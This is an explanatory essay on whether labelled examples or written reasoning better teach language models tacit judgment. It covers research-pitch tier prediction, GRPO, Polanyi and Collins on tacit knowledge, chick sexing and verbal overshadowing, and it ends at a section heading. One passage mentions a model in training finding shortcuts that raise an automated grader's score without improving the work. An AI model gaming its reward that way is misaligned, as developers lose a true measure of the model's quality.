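# Labelled Examples or Written Reasoning: Which Better Teaches a Language Model Tacit Judgment?

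## The claim and the training methods it compares

Tacit judgment is judgment that a person makes reliably without being able to state the rule behind it. Standard examples are an editor's sense that a research idea is promising and a reader's sense that a story is good. Developers would like language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make such judgments too. They can train a model on past cases with their verdicts, or on written reasoning that leads from a case to a verdict. Researchers who trained models to tell from a short research pitch which tier of journal published the study argue that cases with verdicts alone teach tacit judgment better than written reasoning does.

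### One research pitch, three ways to train

Johannes Basch and two colleagues wanted to know whether job applicants hurt their chances by listing video gaming on a résumé. Their idea, written as a pitch of about 150 words, goes roughly like this. Work is becoming more digital, so employers have more reason to care about skills people learn from games. But hiring managers may think gamers are lazy or isolated, and nobody has tested how managers judge gaming when they screen résumés. The study will compare an applicant who games with one who plays volleyball, each at ordinary and high proficiency, and will treat the hobby as a signal of traits that an employer cannot observe. The pitch leaves out the findings, the authors' names and the journal. A human or machine judge must place it in one of four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair or limited.

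Hedrih reported in *Listing gaming on your resume might hurt your job prospects* (2025) that the finished paper appeared in the *Journal of Personnel Psychology*. The researchers who drew up the tiers had put that journal in the lowest one, so the pitch is labelled "limited". A label is the verdict on a case, and an exemplar is a case with its label but no reasons for the verdict.

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of material chosen for a particular job. Fine-tuning for the pitch can take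 three forms.

In **label-only fine-tuning**, the model receives the instructions and the pitch, and the training target is the single word "limited". The training program measures the probability the model gave that word and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (Jungo and Fischer, 2025) describes the same procedure for sorting scanned documents into classes, with only the response tokens counting towards the error, so that the model learns to answer the input rather than reproduce it. Given a new pitch, the fine-tuned model gives a direct answer, outputting a tier and nothing else.

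**Fine-tuning on written reasoning** keeps the same input but adds reasoning to the target before the verdict. The target might be a paragraph observing that the question is narrow, that volleyball is an arbitrary comparison and that the theory is familiar, followed by "limited". The model learns to predict every token of the reasoning as well as the verdict. A journal's decision to publish usually leaves a public record of the verdict but not the deliberation, so a person or another model often has to write the reasoning by working backwards from a known label.

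The third form is **reasoning RL** (reinforcement learning). The model produces its own outputs, a program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. For the pitch, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering with a tier. The reward is 1 if the tier is "limited" and 0 otherwise. Nobody supplies or grades the chain of thought.

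Much of the work on reasoning RL uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores several attempts at the same question against one another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the gaming pitch and two of them end in "limited". Those two score above the group's average, so the update makes their whole text more likely, including the reasons, and makes the other six attempts less likely.

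### Why reasoning RL worked in mathematics and code

The best-known success of this method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model on mathematics, programming and logic problems without first showing it any worked reasoning. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. A rule compared the final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

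On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternatives. DeepSeek had deliberately skipped imitation at this stage because its researchers suspected that human-written solutions limit a model to human ways of thinking and often omit the checking and backtracking it could learn from. They later returned to imitation, using thousands of examples of readable reasoning to train the main model and reasoning text from that large model to train smaller ones.

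*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of why rewarding only the answer can produce long reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the expected reward, and writing out steps first already makes the model more likely to reach a correct answer and be rewarded. If writing out steps does not improve the answers to begin with, the reward gives the model no particular push towards reasoning, or at least towards reasoning that improves the answers.

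Judgments of quality seem poorly suited to this method. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction between verifiable tasks, where a program can check an output against a definite correct answer, and non-verifiable ones such as aesthetics or creativity, where the reward must come from human feedback or another model's opinion. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model in training may find shortcuts that raise an automated grader's score without improving the work. For tasks with no reliable signal, the company relied on human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

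Labels offer a way around this. *OpenReward* (2025) describes earlier projects that trained judge models, which evaluate texts or other models' answers, by rewarding them for correct verdicts. One of these, J1, turned even non-verifiable prompts into judgment tasks with a checkable outcome. In the gaming pitch example, a program can confirm that the model wrote "limited", but not that the idea *is* limited. Rewarding a correct label also tends to do less to favour sound reasoning than rewarding a correct answer to a long calculation, where a faulty step usually spoils the answer. With four tiers, a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time, regardless of the reasoning written before it.

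### The argument in four premises

The case for labels can be set out as follows.

1. Some judgment is tacit: people make it reliably but cannot state the rule they use.
2. Putting a tacit judgment into words makes it worse in people.
3. Reasoning before answering likewise fails to help language models on such tasks, or harms them.
4. So labels transmit the judgment to a model better than training on reasoning does.

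The "so" in premise 4 marks an inference to a plausible explanation, and each step towards it could fail separately. Premise 2 is about human memory and attention. Extending it to premise 3 assumes that a model's chain of thought interferes with its judgment in something like the way talking interferes with a person's, but a language model has no obvious counterpart to a wordless impression that words could disturb. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 moves from how a model answers to how it learns, and a model that reasons badly about research pitches today might reason well about them after a few thousand rewarded attempts.

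An argument for training on written reasons is that they can carry more information than labels. A choice among four tiers conveys at most two bits, while a good paragraph of reasons can convey much more, including which features of the pitch mattered. If experts can articulate even part of what they notice, training on their reasons should require fewer cases. A proponent of labels has to reply that the reasons experts give are not the ones that led to their judgments, and that reply depends on premises 1 and 2.

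Premise 4 could be true even if the rest of the argument is false. Label-only fine-tuning gives the model the right answer every time, whereas reinforcement learning only gives the training program a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. That difference alone might make label-only fine-tuning work better, on both tacit and non-tacit tasks.

### Two choices inside one comparison

"Examples versus reasoning" combines two separate choices. One is whether the model writes reasoning before its verdict, and the other is whether it learns by imitating a target or by earning a reward. Together, these choices give four methods, shown here with the gaming pitch.

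| | Learns by imitation | Learns by reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes only the label** | *Label-only fine-tuning.* The target is "limited". | *Reward without reasoning (rarely tested).* The model outputs one tier and earns 1 if it is "limited", otherwise 0. |
| **Writes reasoning, then the label** | *Fine-tuning on written reasoning.* The target is a supplied paragraph of reasons ending in "limited". | *Reasoning RL.* The model writes its own reasons and a tier, and earns 1 if the tier is "limited", otherwise 0. |

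Label-only fine-tuning and reasoning RL are diagonally opposite in this table, so they differ both in whether the model reasons and in whether it is trained with a reward. If label-only fine-tuning does better, either the reasoning or the reward could explain the gap. Training a model with a reward but no reasoning would help separate the two. If that model does about as well as the label-only one, the reasoning is the more likely cause. If it does as badly as the reasoning RL model, the reward is the more likely cause, and the gap is only weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

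A few research groups have trained models in this cell. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) includes a simple example in which a model recognises objects in images. The prompt forbids any reasoning, and the model earns 1 if its entire output matches the correct class and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a "No Think" variant of a model that reads several candidate solutions to a problem and produces a final answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with and without a chain of thought on puzzles that a rule can score. *Think or Not?* (2025) covers all four cells for one task, in which a model chooses actions on an Android phone from screen images.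 All of these tasks have settled answers, and none requires anything like an editor's taste.

Keeping reasoning out of this cell is also harder than it looks, even with recent hybrid models whose thinking mode can be switched off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, switched it off in three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The models began to reason inside their answers. In the largest model, the average response grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words and phrases that mark second thoughts, such as "wait", became ten times as frequent. Switching off the thinking mode therefore does little to prevent reasoning if the model can keep writing. For the pitch, the experimenter would have to cut the output off after the tier, or withhold the reward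 from any response that contains more than the tier.

### What would count as evidence for premise 4

A fair test gives each method the same labels, starting model and scoring. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) follows this design in a distant field, visual reasoning by a model that generates video. Every run started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, and used the same 50,000 training cases. One run used supervised fine-tuning, and two used reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning runs differed only in the source of the reward, so that is the only candidate cause of any gap between their results.

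In a more relevant comparison, Jungo and Fischer trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on the same 1,600 labelled document scans in 16 classes, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by GRPO, and tested both versions on the same images. But GRPO also rewarded the model for including a reasoning section, which label-only fine-tuning does not ask for, so even this careful comparison changes both the training method and the use of written reasoning.

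Each of the three conditions is easy to break without noticing. Developers often release one version of a model for direct answers and another already trained to reason, and these are different starting models even if they share a name and size. Scoring can also differ. An experimenter may read a direct answer from the model's probabilities for the four tiers, but has to sample a reasoned answer, perhaps several times, and then average the results or take a vote. For fine-tuning on written reasoning, "same labels" is the hardest condition to meet because the reasoning adds information beyond the labels. If a stronger model wrote the reasoning, the student also learns from that model's judgment.

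A model in the reasoning row may not actually use its reasoning. Yu and colleagues test for this by cutting a chain of thought short at successive points and making the model answer at each one. If the model gives nearly the same probability to its final answer from the start, the text that followed did not produce that answer, and the model was in effect answering directly.

Even if labels clearly beat written reasoning on research pitches, tacitness might not be the reason. Testing whether it is requires the same comparison on a second task where people *can* state the rule, such as sorting invoices from letters. If labels win there by the same margin, the training methods probably explain the result without premises 1 and 2.

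## What makes a judgment tacit

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on the concept, quotes his main example, that people can recognize a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how.

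In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguishes two ways of being aware of something: attending to it and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular movements to stay upright. She makes those movements correctly, so she must know how to make them, but she cannot list them. Polanyi calls knowledge tacit when people rely on it in this way and cannot say what it consists of.

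He also cites an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock after the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters had written the list of shock syllables, so a judgment can be tacit for the person making it even when the rule behind it is easy to write down.

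### Why people cannot say what they know

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had succeeded using written sources alone. One electrical lead had to be short, and scientists who copied a working machine made it short without knowing that the length mattered. People explained the reason in terms of inductance only later.

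Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals acquire it by living and talking with the group's members. The rules of a language are the usual example. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers of the book, adds the case of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins believes that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that they cannot spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

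Journal editors and prize juries seem to depend on collective tacit knowledge, because a community holds and keeps revising the standard for an interesting question or a fresh story. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), who trained models to predict journal tiers, base their argument for labels on this in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They call the judgment of research ideas a paradigm of collective tacit knowledge.

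Collins observed such a judgment when he sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They would not. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists eight reasons, most of which came from the physicists themselves. For example, they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper's style was subtly wrong. The physicists could give reasons for their judgment, but they had no precise rule for making it. Collins and Thorne note that someone could build an index of excessive self-citation, but nobody would know where to set the limit, and their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

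Five of the eight reasons concern the author, the journal or the pattern of citations. Someone judging a research pitch with the names removed can't see any of these, so they have to use some other part of the community's knowledge.

Collins and Thorne doubt that language models can acquire such knowledge, because experts form it in conversation within small closed groups and models learn from text. They concede that a model might happen to learn similar criteria from statistical patterns in written text. Publication verdicts are an obvious place to look for these criteria, since each verdict records the outcome of discussions that the model had no access to. Collins (2024) also grants, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older programs built from hand-written rules.

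### Polanyi's paradox

Programmers traditionally automated a task by writing out its steps, which is impossible if nobody can state them. The economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, calls this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. In his example, a programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no arms or no back. If the programmer makes those features optional, small tables start to count as chairs. With machine learning, the programmer can instead supply a large set of labelled pictures, and the algorithm estimates which attributes make the label "chair" more likely.

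Autor found this method's results inconsistent and doubted that it would soon automate the vast majority of tasks. He also said some researchers suspected that such systems would be right on average but miss the most informative exceptions. Language models have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs, one of his examples of a tacit task, largely by predicting text that people had written.

That success favours learning from examples over programming by hand. It has little bearing on the choice between label-only fine-tuning and reasoning RL, because both learn from labelled cases and neither requires anyone to write down a rule. Polanyi's paradox explains why programmers stopped trying to define chairs, but it takes a separate argument to show that a model should identify a chair without first writing out its reasoning.

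### Four lookalikes

Whether a judgment is tacit is a separate question from whether anyone can check it. Recognising an old classmate is tacit because we can't fully explain how we do it, but she can confirm that we are right by giving her name. A historian can set out every step of an argument about whether a country would be richer today had it lost a certain war, so that judgment need not be tacit, even though nobody can check the answer.

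Tacit judgment is also different from subjective judgment. Most English speakers hear that "a red big car" is wrong and cannot say why, but their judgment isn't subjective, because they agree with one another. A traveller's preference for always taking the cheapest flight is subjective, but she can state it in full.

A judgment can also be noisy, varying when it should not, without being tacit. Two stewards who estimate a crowd by the same written method, counting the heads in one square and multiplying by the number of squares, will get different totals.

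Judgment that nobody has yet tried to put into words is the hardest to distinguish from tacit judgment. The laser's short lead was an example, and one sentence was enough to convey it once someone had noticed it. Balancing on a bicycle is tacit even though Polanyi published a formula relating the rider's lean and speed to the curve she must steer, because no one can ride by using the formula.

Research pitches have all four difficulties. Verdicts on them are hard to check, partly a matter of preference and very noisy, and the standards behind them may simply not have been described fully.

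### The chick sexers

Philosophers and psychologists often use chick sexing as an example of tacit skill. Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, when the sexes look almost identical. Professional sexers sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

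Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, set out to find the rule. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region in a set of published pictures. He marked a bead of tissue about the size of a pinhead. They then saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

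Next they asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort 18 of the pictures by sex. Half then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet that explained where to find the bead and described a male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as pointed or flat. Everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order, without being told how well they had done. The instructed group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the uninstructed group's fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures.

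The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation across pictures between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82 after the instruction. This suggests the sheet captured much of what professionals look at.

This result supports only a limited conclusion. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can press the tissue to make its shape clearer. The researchers did not assign novices to the two groups at random, since the groups came from different universities. The sheet also included sketches of typical males and females, so it combined a rule with examples.

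Professional training had used labels alone. Trainees sexed live birds, experts checked their answers, and none of the five professionals remembered seeing a diagram. By their own estimates, they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their peak. Biederman and Shiffrar think much of the later learning was spent memorising rare types in which the bead is hard to interpret. A minute of verbal instruction replaced a good part of the practice on common birds, but examples may still have been the only way to learn the rare types.

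Polanyi's answer to such cases was that finding out later how people balance on a bicycle does not show that they could have told anyone before. He is right about the sexers, whose skill was tacit for them until someone else found the rule. But a judgment is tacit in this weak sense whenever the judge cannot state the rule, even if someone else could. It is tacit in the strong sense only if nobody could. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticises Collins for a similar confusion in treating cycling as less tacit for a human rider because a robot might ride by formula.

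Even weakly tacit judgment is a problem for fine-tuning on experts' written reasons, because the experts will leave out or misreport what they rely on. Reasoning RL avoids this problem, since a model could in principle discover the equivalent of the bead by itself and be rewarded for it. Only strongly tacit judgment would rule that out.

### Formulas that beat the judge they copy

Psychologists had already found a way to infer a judge's rule from their ratings, without asking them to state it. Suppose an admissions officer rates 200 applicants, each described by grades, a test score and a mark for their references. A statistician finds the weights on those three numbers that best reproduce the officer's ratings, then uses the resulting formula to rate new applicants. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, calls such a formula a bootstrapping model. It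 often predicts the real outcome, such as later grades, better than the judge does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used clinicians' diagnoses to analyse when this should happen.

The explanation takes a little algebra. Let *m* be the correlation between the formula's scores and the outcome, and *R* the correlation between the formula's scores and the judge's ratings. Subtracting the formula from the ratings leaves a remainder, and *e* is the correlation of that remainder with the outcome. The judge's own accuracy is then

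*R* × *m* + √(1 − *R*²) × *e*.

If the remainder is only inconsistency, caused by tiredness or mood, then *e* is zero. With *R* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.5, the judge scores 0.4 and the formula 0.5. To match the formula, the judge would need an *e* of about 0.17, which requires insight that the formula misses. Goldberg's clinicians, who used personality-test scores to tell psychosis from neurosis, had a little such insight. Usually, judges have too little of it to make up for their inconsistency.

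This is encouraging for learning from labels. The formula is fitted only to cases and verdicts, and it can outperform the judge it was fitted to because it leaves out the judge's lapses. The result counts somewhat against the idea that holistic judgment is inexpressible, since three weights can approximate a judge who claims to weigh the whole person. The judge may be unable to state those weights, which is tacitness in the weak sense.

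There are two reasons for caution. First, someone had already turned each applicant into three numbers, and the tacit skill may lie in reading a reference letter and giving it a mark. A research pitch is prose that nobody has marked. Second, Dawes found that linear formulas with random weights also did better than real judges, provided that each weight had the right sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes using equal weights to help decide which bullet the Denver police should use. If almost any sensible weights will work, a formula's success is weak evidence that it has captured what its judge knew. The same doubt applies to a language model that outperforms the experts whose verdicts it learned from.

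### When to trust an intuition

No one needs to explain a judgment unless it is reliable. W. I. B. Beveridge, a Cambridge animal pathologist, wrote in 1957 that a scientist with taste feels that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why". He added, in a passage that Popova reproduces in *On Scientific Taste*, that only results can show how reliable the feeling is.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had prolonged practice with good feedback. Chick sexers meet both conditions. One hatchery paid them a cent for each bird they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

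Editors get worse feedback. An editor who rejects a paper may wait years to learn whether it mattered, and often never finds out. But she constantly sees what other editors and reviewers accept, so her intuition is more reliable about what her field will publish than about what will turn out to be important. A journal-tier label records what the field published.

### Reviewers who barely agree

Reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree, and researchers measure how much with a statistic called kappa. It corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

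kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2010), which found an average kappa of 0.17 for peer review. If two reviewers each accept half of all papers, they will agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58%. With four equally common tiers, chance agreement would be 25%, and the same kappa would mean about 38%. Gong and colleagues' own panels agreed even less on research pitches, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05.

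People who agree only weakly can still share a standard. Suppose each reviewer's score is a faint common signal plus independent error. Averaging many scores cancels most of the error and keeps the signal. If 0.17 were the correlation between two reviewers' scores, a standard formula would put the reliability of an average at 0.38 for three reviewers, 0.67 for ten and 0.91 for fifty. The 0.17 is a kappa, which is not quite a correlation, so these figures are only illustrative. Gong and colleagues argue similarly that a field combines thousands of noisy judgments over decades into a consistent ranking.

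However, no single paper gets fifty reviewers. Its label rests on the opinions of a few people, so opinions have to be pooled across papers. Over several thousand labelled cases, individual reviewers' quirks don't push the labels in any consistent direction, but the preferences most reviewers share keep recurring, and a model can learn them.

The model may learn something other than quality. A preference that reviewers share can be a prejudice, for instance in favour of fashionable topics. And if reviewers disagree because they belong to rival schools, the average is a compromise that none of them holds. Low kappa does show that a lone reviewer does not judge research reliably, so if there is a tacit judgment here, it belongs to the field.

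### A test, and a verdict on premise 1

The following procedure would show whether a task needs tacit judgment.

1. Compare the judges' verdicts with real outcomes or, failing that, with the pooled verdicts of a separate group of judges. If they do not match better than chance, there is no reliable judgment to explain.
2. Ask the best judges to write down their rule, and have novices apply it to new cases. If the novices do as well as the judges, the judgment was explicit or merely unwritten.
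3. If the novices fall short, let outsiders look for a rule by interviewing the judges or fitting a formula to their verdicts, and test that rule on novices as well. If it works, the judgment was tacit only in the weak sense.
4. Give other novices labelled cases and no rule, for the same length of time. If they overtake the novices who had the rule, the examples carry something that nobody has yet managed to say.

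Much of chick sexing proves to be weakly tacit at step 3, but face recognition gets past that step. British police once built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but Polanyi reports that the picture could serve only as one clue among others.

For research pitches, the evidence is incomplete. Gong and colleagues came close to step 2 when they gave eleven leading language models a set of instructions derived from experts. The models averaged 31.1%, where guessing would score 25%. This shows only that one set of instructions failed with one kind of novice, and not finding a rule is weak evidence that none exists. Biederman, for example, had puzzled over the chick pictures on and off for almost two decades before Carlson showed him where to look.

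Premise 1 is therefore true in its weak sense. People make some reliable judgments by rules they cannot state, and a field's judgment of research may well be among them. That is enough to cast doubt on experts' written reasons as training material. But an argument against reasoning RL would need the strong sense, in which nobody could put the judgment into words, and that remains unproved for research pitches.

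## What putting a judgment into words does to people

According to premise 2, people judge worse when they put a tacit judgment into words. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1970s, and three claims about it are easy to confuse. The first is that describing or explaining a judgment after it has formed makes it worse. The second is that people learn less from examples if they look for a rule while studying them. The third is that people learn less from being told a rule than from being shown examples.

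Most of the famous experiments test what happens when people put into words a judgment they have already formed. Only the claims about rule-seeking and instruction concern learning, so only they are directly relevant to how to train a language model.

### Jams, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for students who had given no reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

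In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, whereas rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

The "expert opinion" on courses came from student evaluations, and a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they instead judged choices by whether people stayed happy with them.

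Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. Twenty-two wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 answered questions about their studies and career plans. The experimenter dropped the written reasons in a bin, so nobody expected to defend them. Each woman then rated the posters and picked one to take home while alone in the room.

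In the control group, 20 of the 21 women (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, where zero was average, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26.

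Before choosing, the women who gave reasons rated the poster they would take home as highly as the control group rated theirs, so they had not settled for one they disliked. Their ratings of the five posters were also as spread out as the control group's, which indicates that writing had not made their preferences less distinct.

Wilson and colleagues found a better explanation in the reasons the women wrote. For each humorous poster, the women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking it and 0.92 for disliking it, even though the control group rated these posters low. For the paintings, the averages were closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. Apparently people find it easier to name what they like about a cat photograph than about a Monet. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, people notice the features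 they can easily name and adopt the opinion those features imply. Weeks later, they have forgotten the reasons and see the poster in their usual way again.

If that is right, giving reasons should do harm only when the reasons that come easily conflict with the first impression. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, where there is little conflict because the features people can name are probably the ones that matter to them. Knowledge should also reduce the harm somewhat, because people who know a subject tend to have beliefs about it that agree with one another. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.56 out of 9 on average, against 7.39 in the control group. Among women who had taken more, those who gave reasons averaged 6.50, against 6.25 in the control group. This comparison included only 35 women, and knowledge made no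 detectable difference to which poster they took home.

The little evidence available suggests that longer reflection does not repair the damage. In another study by Wilson and a colleague, people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

A bolder theory held that conscious deliberation itself is the problem. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people choose better among complicated options, such as cars with a dozen attributes each, if an unrelated task distracts them before they decide. *On Making the Right Choice* (Nieuwenstein et al., 2015) tested this on 399 people under the conditions its supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. Its meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, showed that the positive findings came from studies with small samples. This does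 not undermine the poster result, because thinking quietly about a choice differs from writing out reasons for it. But it removes the most general argument for trusting a snap judgment over a considered one.

### Describing a face

Verbal overshadowing is the finding that describing something in words can impair later recognition or judgment of it. The term comes from *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990). Participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Some first wrote a description of him, while others did an unrelated writing task. In two of the experiments, those who wrote a description were 22 and 25 percentage points less likely to identify him.

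These experiments were small. For the one with the 22-point gap, the data were compatible with a true effect anywhere from less than one point to 44 points. A later meta-analysis put the average effect at about 12 points. Another researcher then showed that the published studies contained more successes than such small samples should produce, which suggests that some failures went unpublished.

*Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) describes how 31 laboratories in ten countries repeated the experiment to measure the size of the effect, using a common plan that Schooler helped write. Participants watched the 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After a 20-minute crossword, they saw the lineup. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, with a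 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.2. No single laboratory's result was distinguishable from zero.

However, the organisers had put the tasks in the wrong order. The experiment they meant to repeat, which had found the 25-point gap, put the 20-minute break before the description. One laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the laboratories then reran the study in the intended order. Describing the robber lowered accuracy by 16 points, with an interval from 12 to 20, and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction.

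Verbal overshadowing of faces is therefore real, and its size depends heavily on timing. The reason is less clear, because changing the order moves the description both further from the robbery and closer to the lineup, and Alogna and colleagues could not separate the two. If only the gap between description and lineup matters, the harm may wear off within minutes and would affect few police witnesses. A language model's chain of thought comes immediately before its answer, so the short gap is the relevant one if the analogy with people holds.

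### Three explanations and their predictions

The explanation for the posters, that attention moves to features that are easy to name, is about preferences. For recognition, *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) compares three other explanations, which make different predictions. Words may interfere with the original memory. Describing may shift a person from taking in the whole to inspecting the parts. Or it may make people reluctant to pick anyone, because they need to be surer before responding.

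| Explanation | Recognition of a face that nobody described | After a break between description and test | When people must pick someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words interfere with the memory | No harm | No particular reason for the harm to fade | Harm remains |
| Processing style changes | Harm | Harm fades | Harm remains |
| Threshold for responding rises | Harm possible | Harm may fade | No harm |
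| *What experiments found* | *Harm* | *Less harm* | *Mixed results* |

Interference is the most intuitive explanation. A witness writes that the robber had thin lips, and later remembers the phrase instead of the mouth. In one study, the harm was greatest when participants had to fill 25 lines with description even if they were guessing, which probably led them to invent details. The original memory may still survive, however. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing* (Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, 1997) cites an experiment from the 1990 paper in which giving people less time to recognise a picture reduced the impairment. The experiment was based on the idea that people retrieve the accurate visual memory before the verbal one, so the words don't interfere with a quick answer.

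Interference does not explain all the findings. Several studies found no relation between how well people described something and how well they recognised it. In others, describing a man's face impaired recognition of a woman's face, and describing a car impaired recognition of a face. In these cases the description could hardly have distorted the memory, because it was of something else.

A change in processing style would explain these results, since people recognise faces largely as wholes but have words mainly for the parts. Macrae and Lewis (2001) tested this idea without asking anyone to describe the robber. After the video, they showed people large letters made of small ones, such as an S built from many Js. Those who named the small letters later identified the robber less often than a control group, and those who named the large letters identified him more often. In a separate experiment,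 listening to music or working on a maze after the description removed the harm. But Chin and Schooler concede that very few researchers had tried to measure the change in processing directly.

If describing a face only raises the threshold for responding, people's memory for the face may be unharmed. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) found that people who had described the robber did better than others when he was missing from the lineup, because they were more willing to say he wasn't there. When participants had to choose a photograph, describing him no longer hurt their performance. Other experiments did find harm under a forced choice, so a higher threshold cannot fully explain the effect.

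The large replication hints at the same caution. When people who had described the robber made a mistake, they were less likely than the control group to accuse an innocent man and more likely to say that the robber was not there. The share of false accusations among their errors was 12 points lower in the first study and 15 points lower in the second. Every lineup included the robber, so caution could only lower their scores. Greater caution may therefore explain part of the 16-point loss, but the experiment cannot show how much.

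This possibility matters for premise 2. An editor who writes out her reasons might become harsher without getting worse at telling strong ideas from weak ones. Anyone who counted only how many good papers she recognised would mistake her higher threshold for worse judgment.

Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations. If they are right, a result about faces is a poor guide to judgments of research or stories unless the same mechanism operates in both.

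### Experts who have the words

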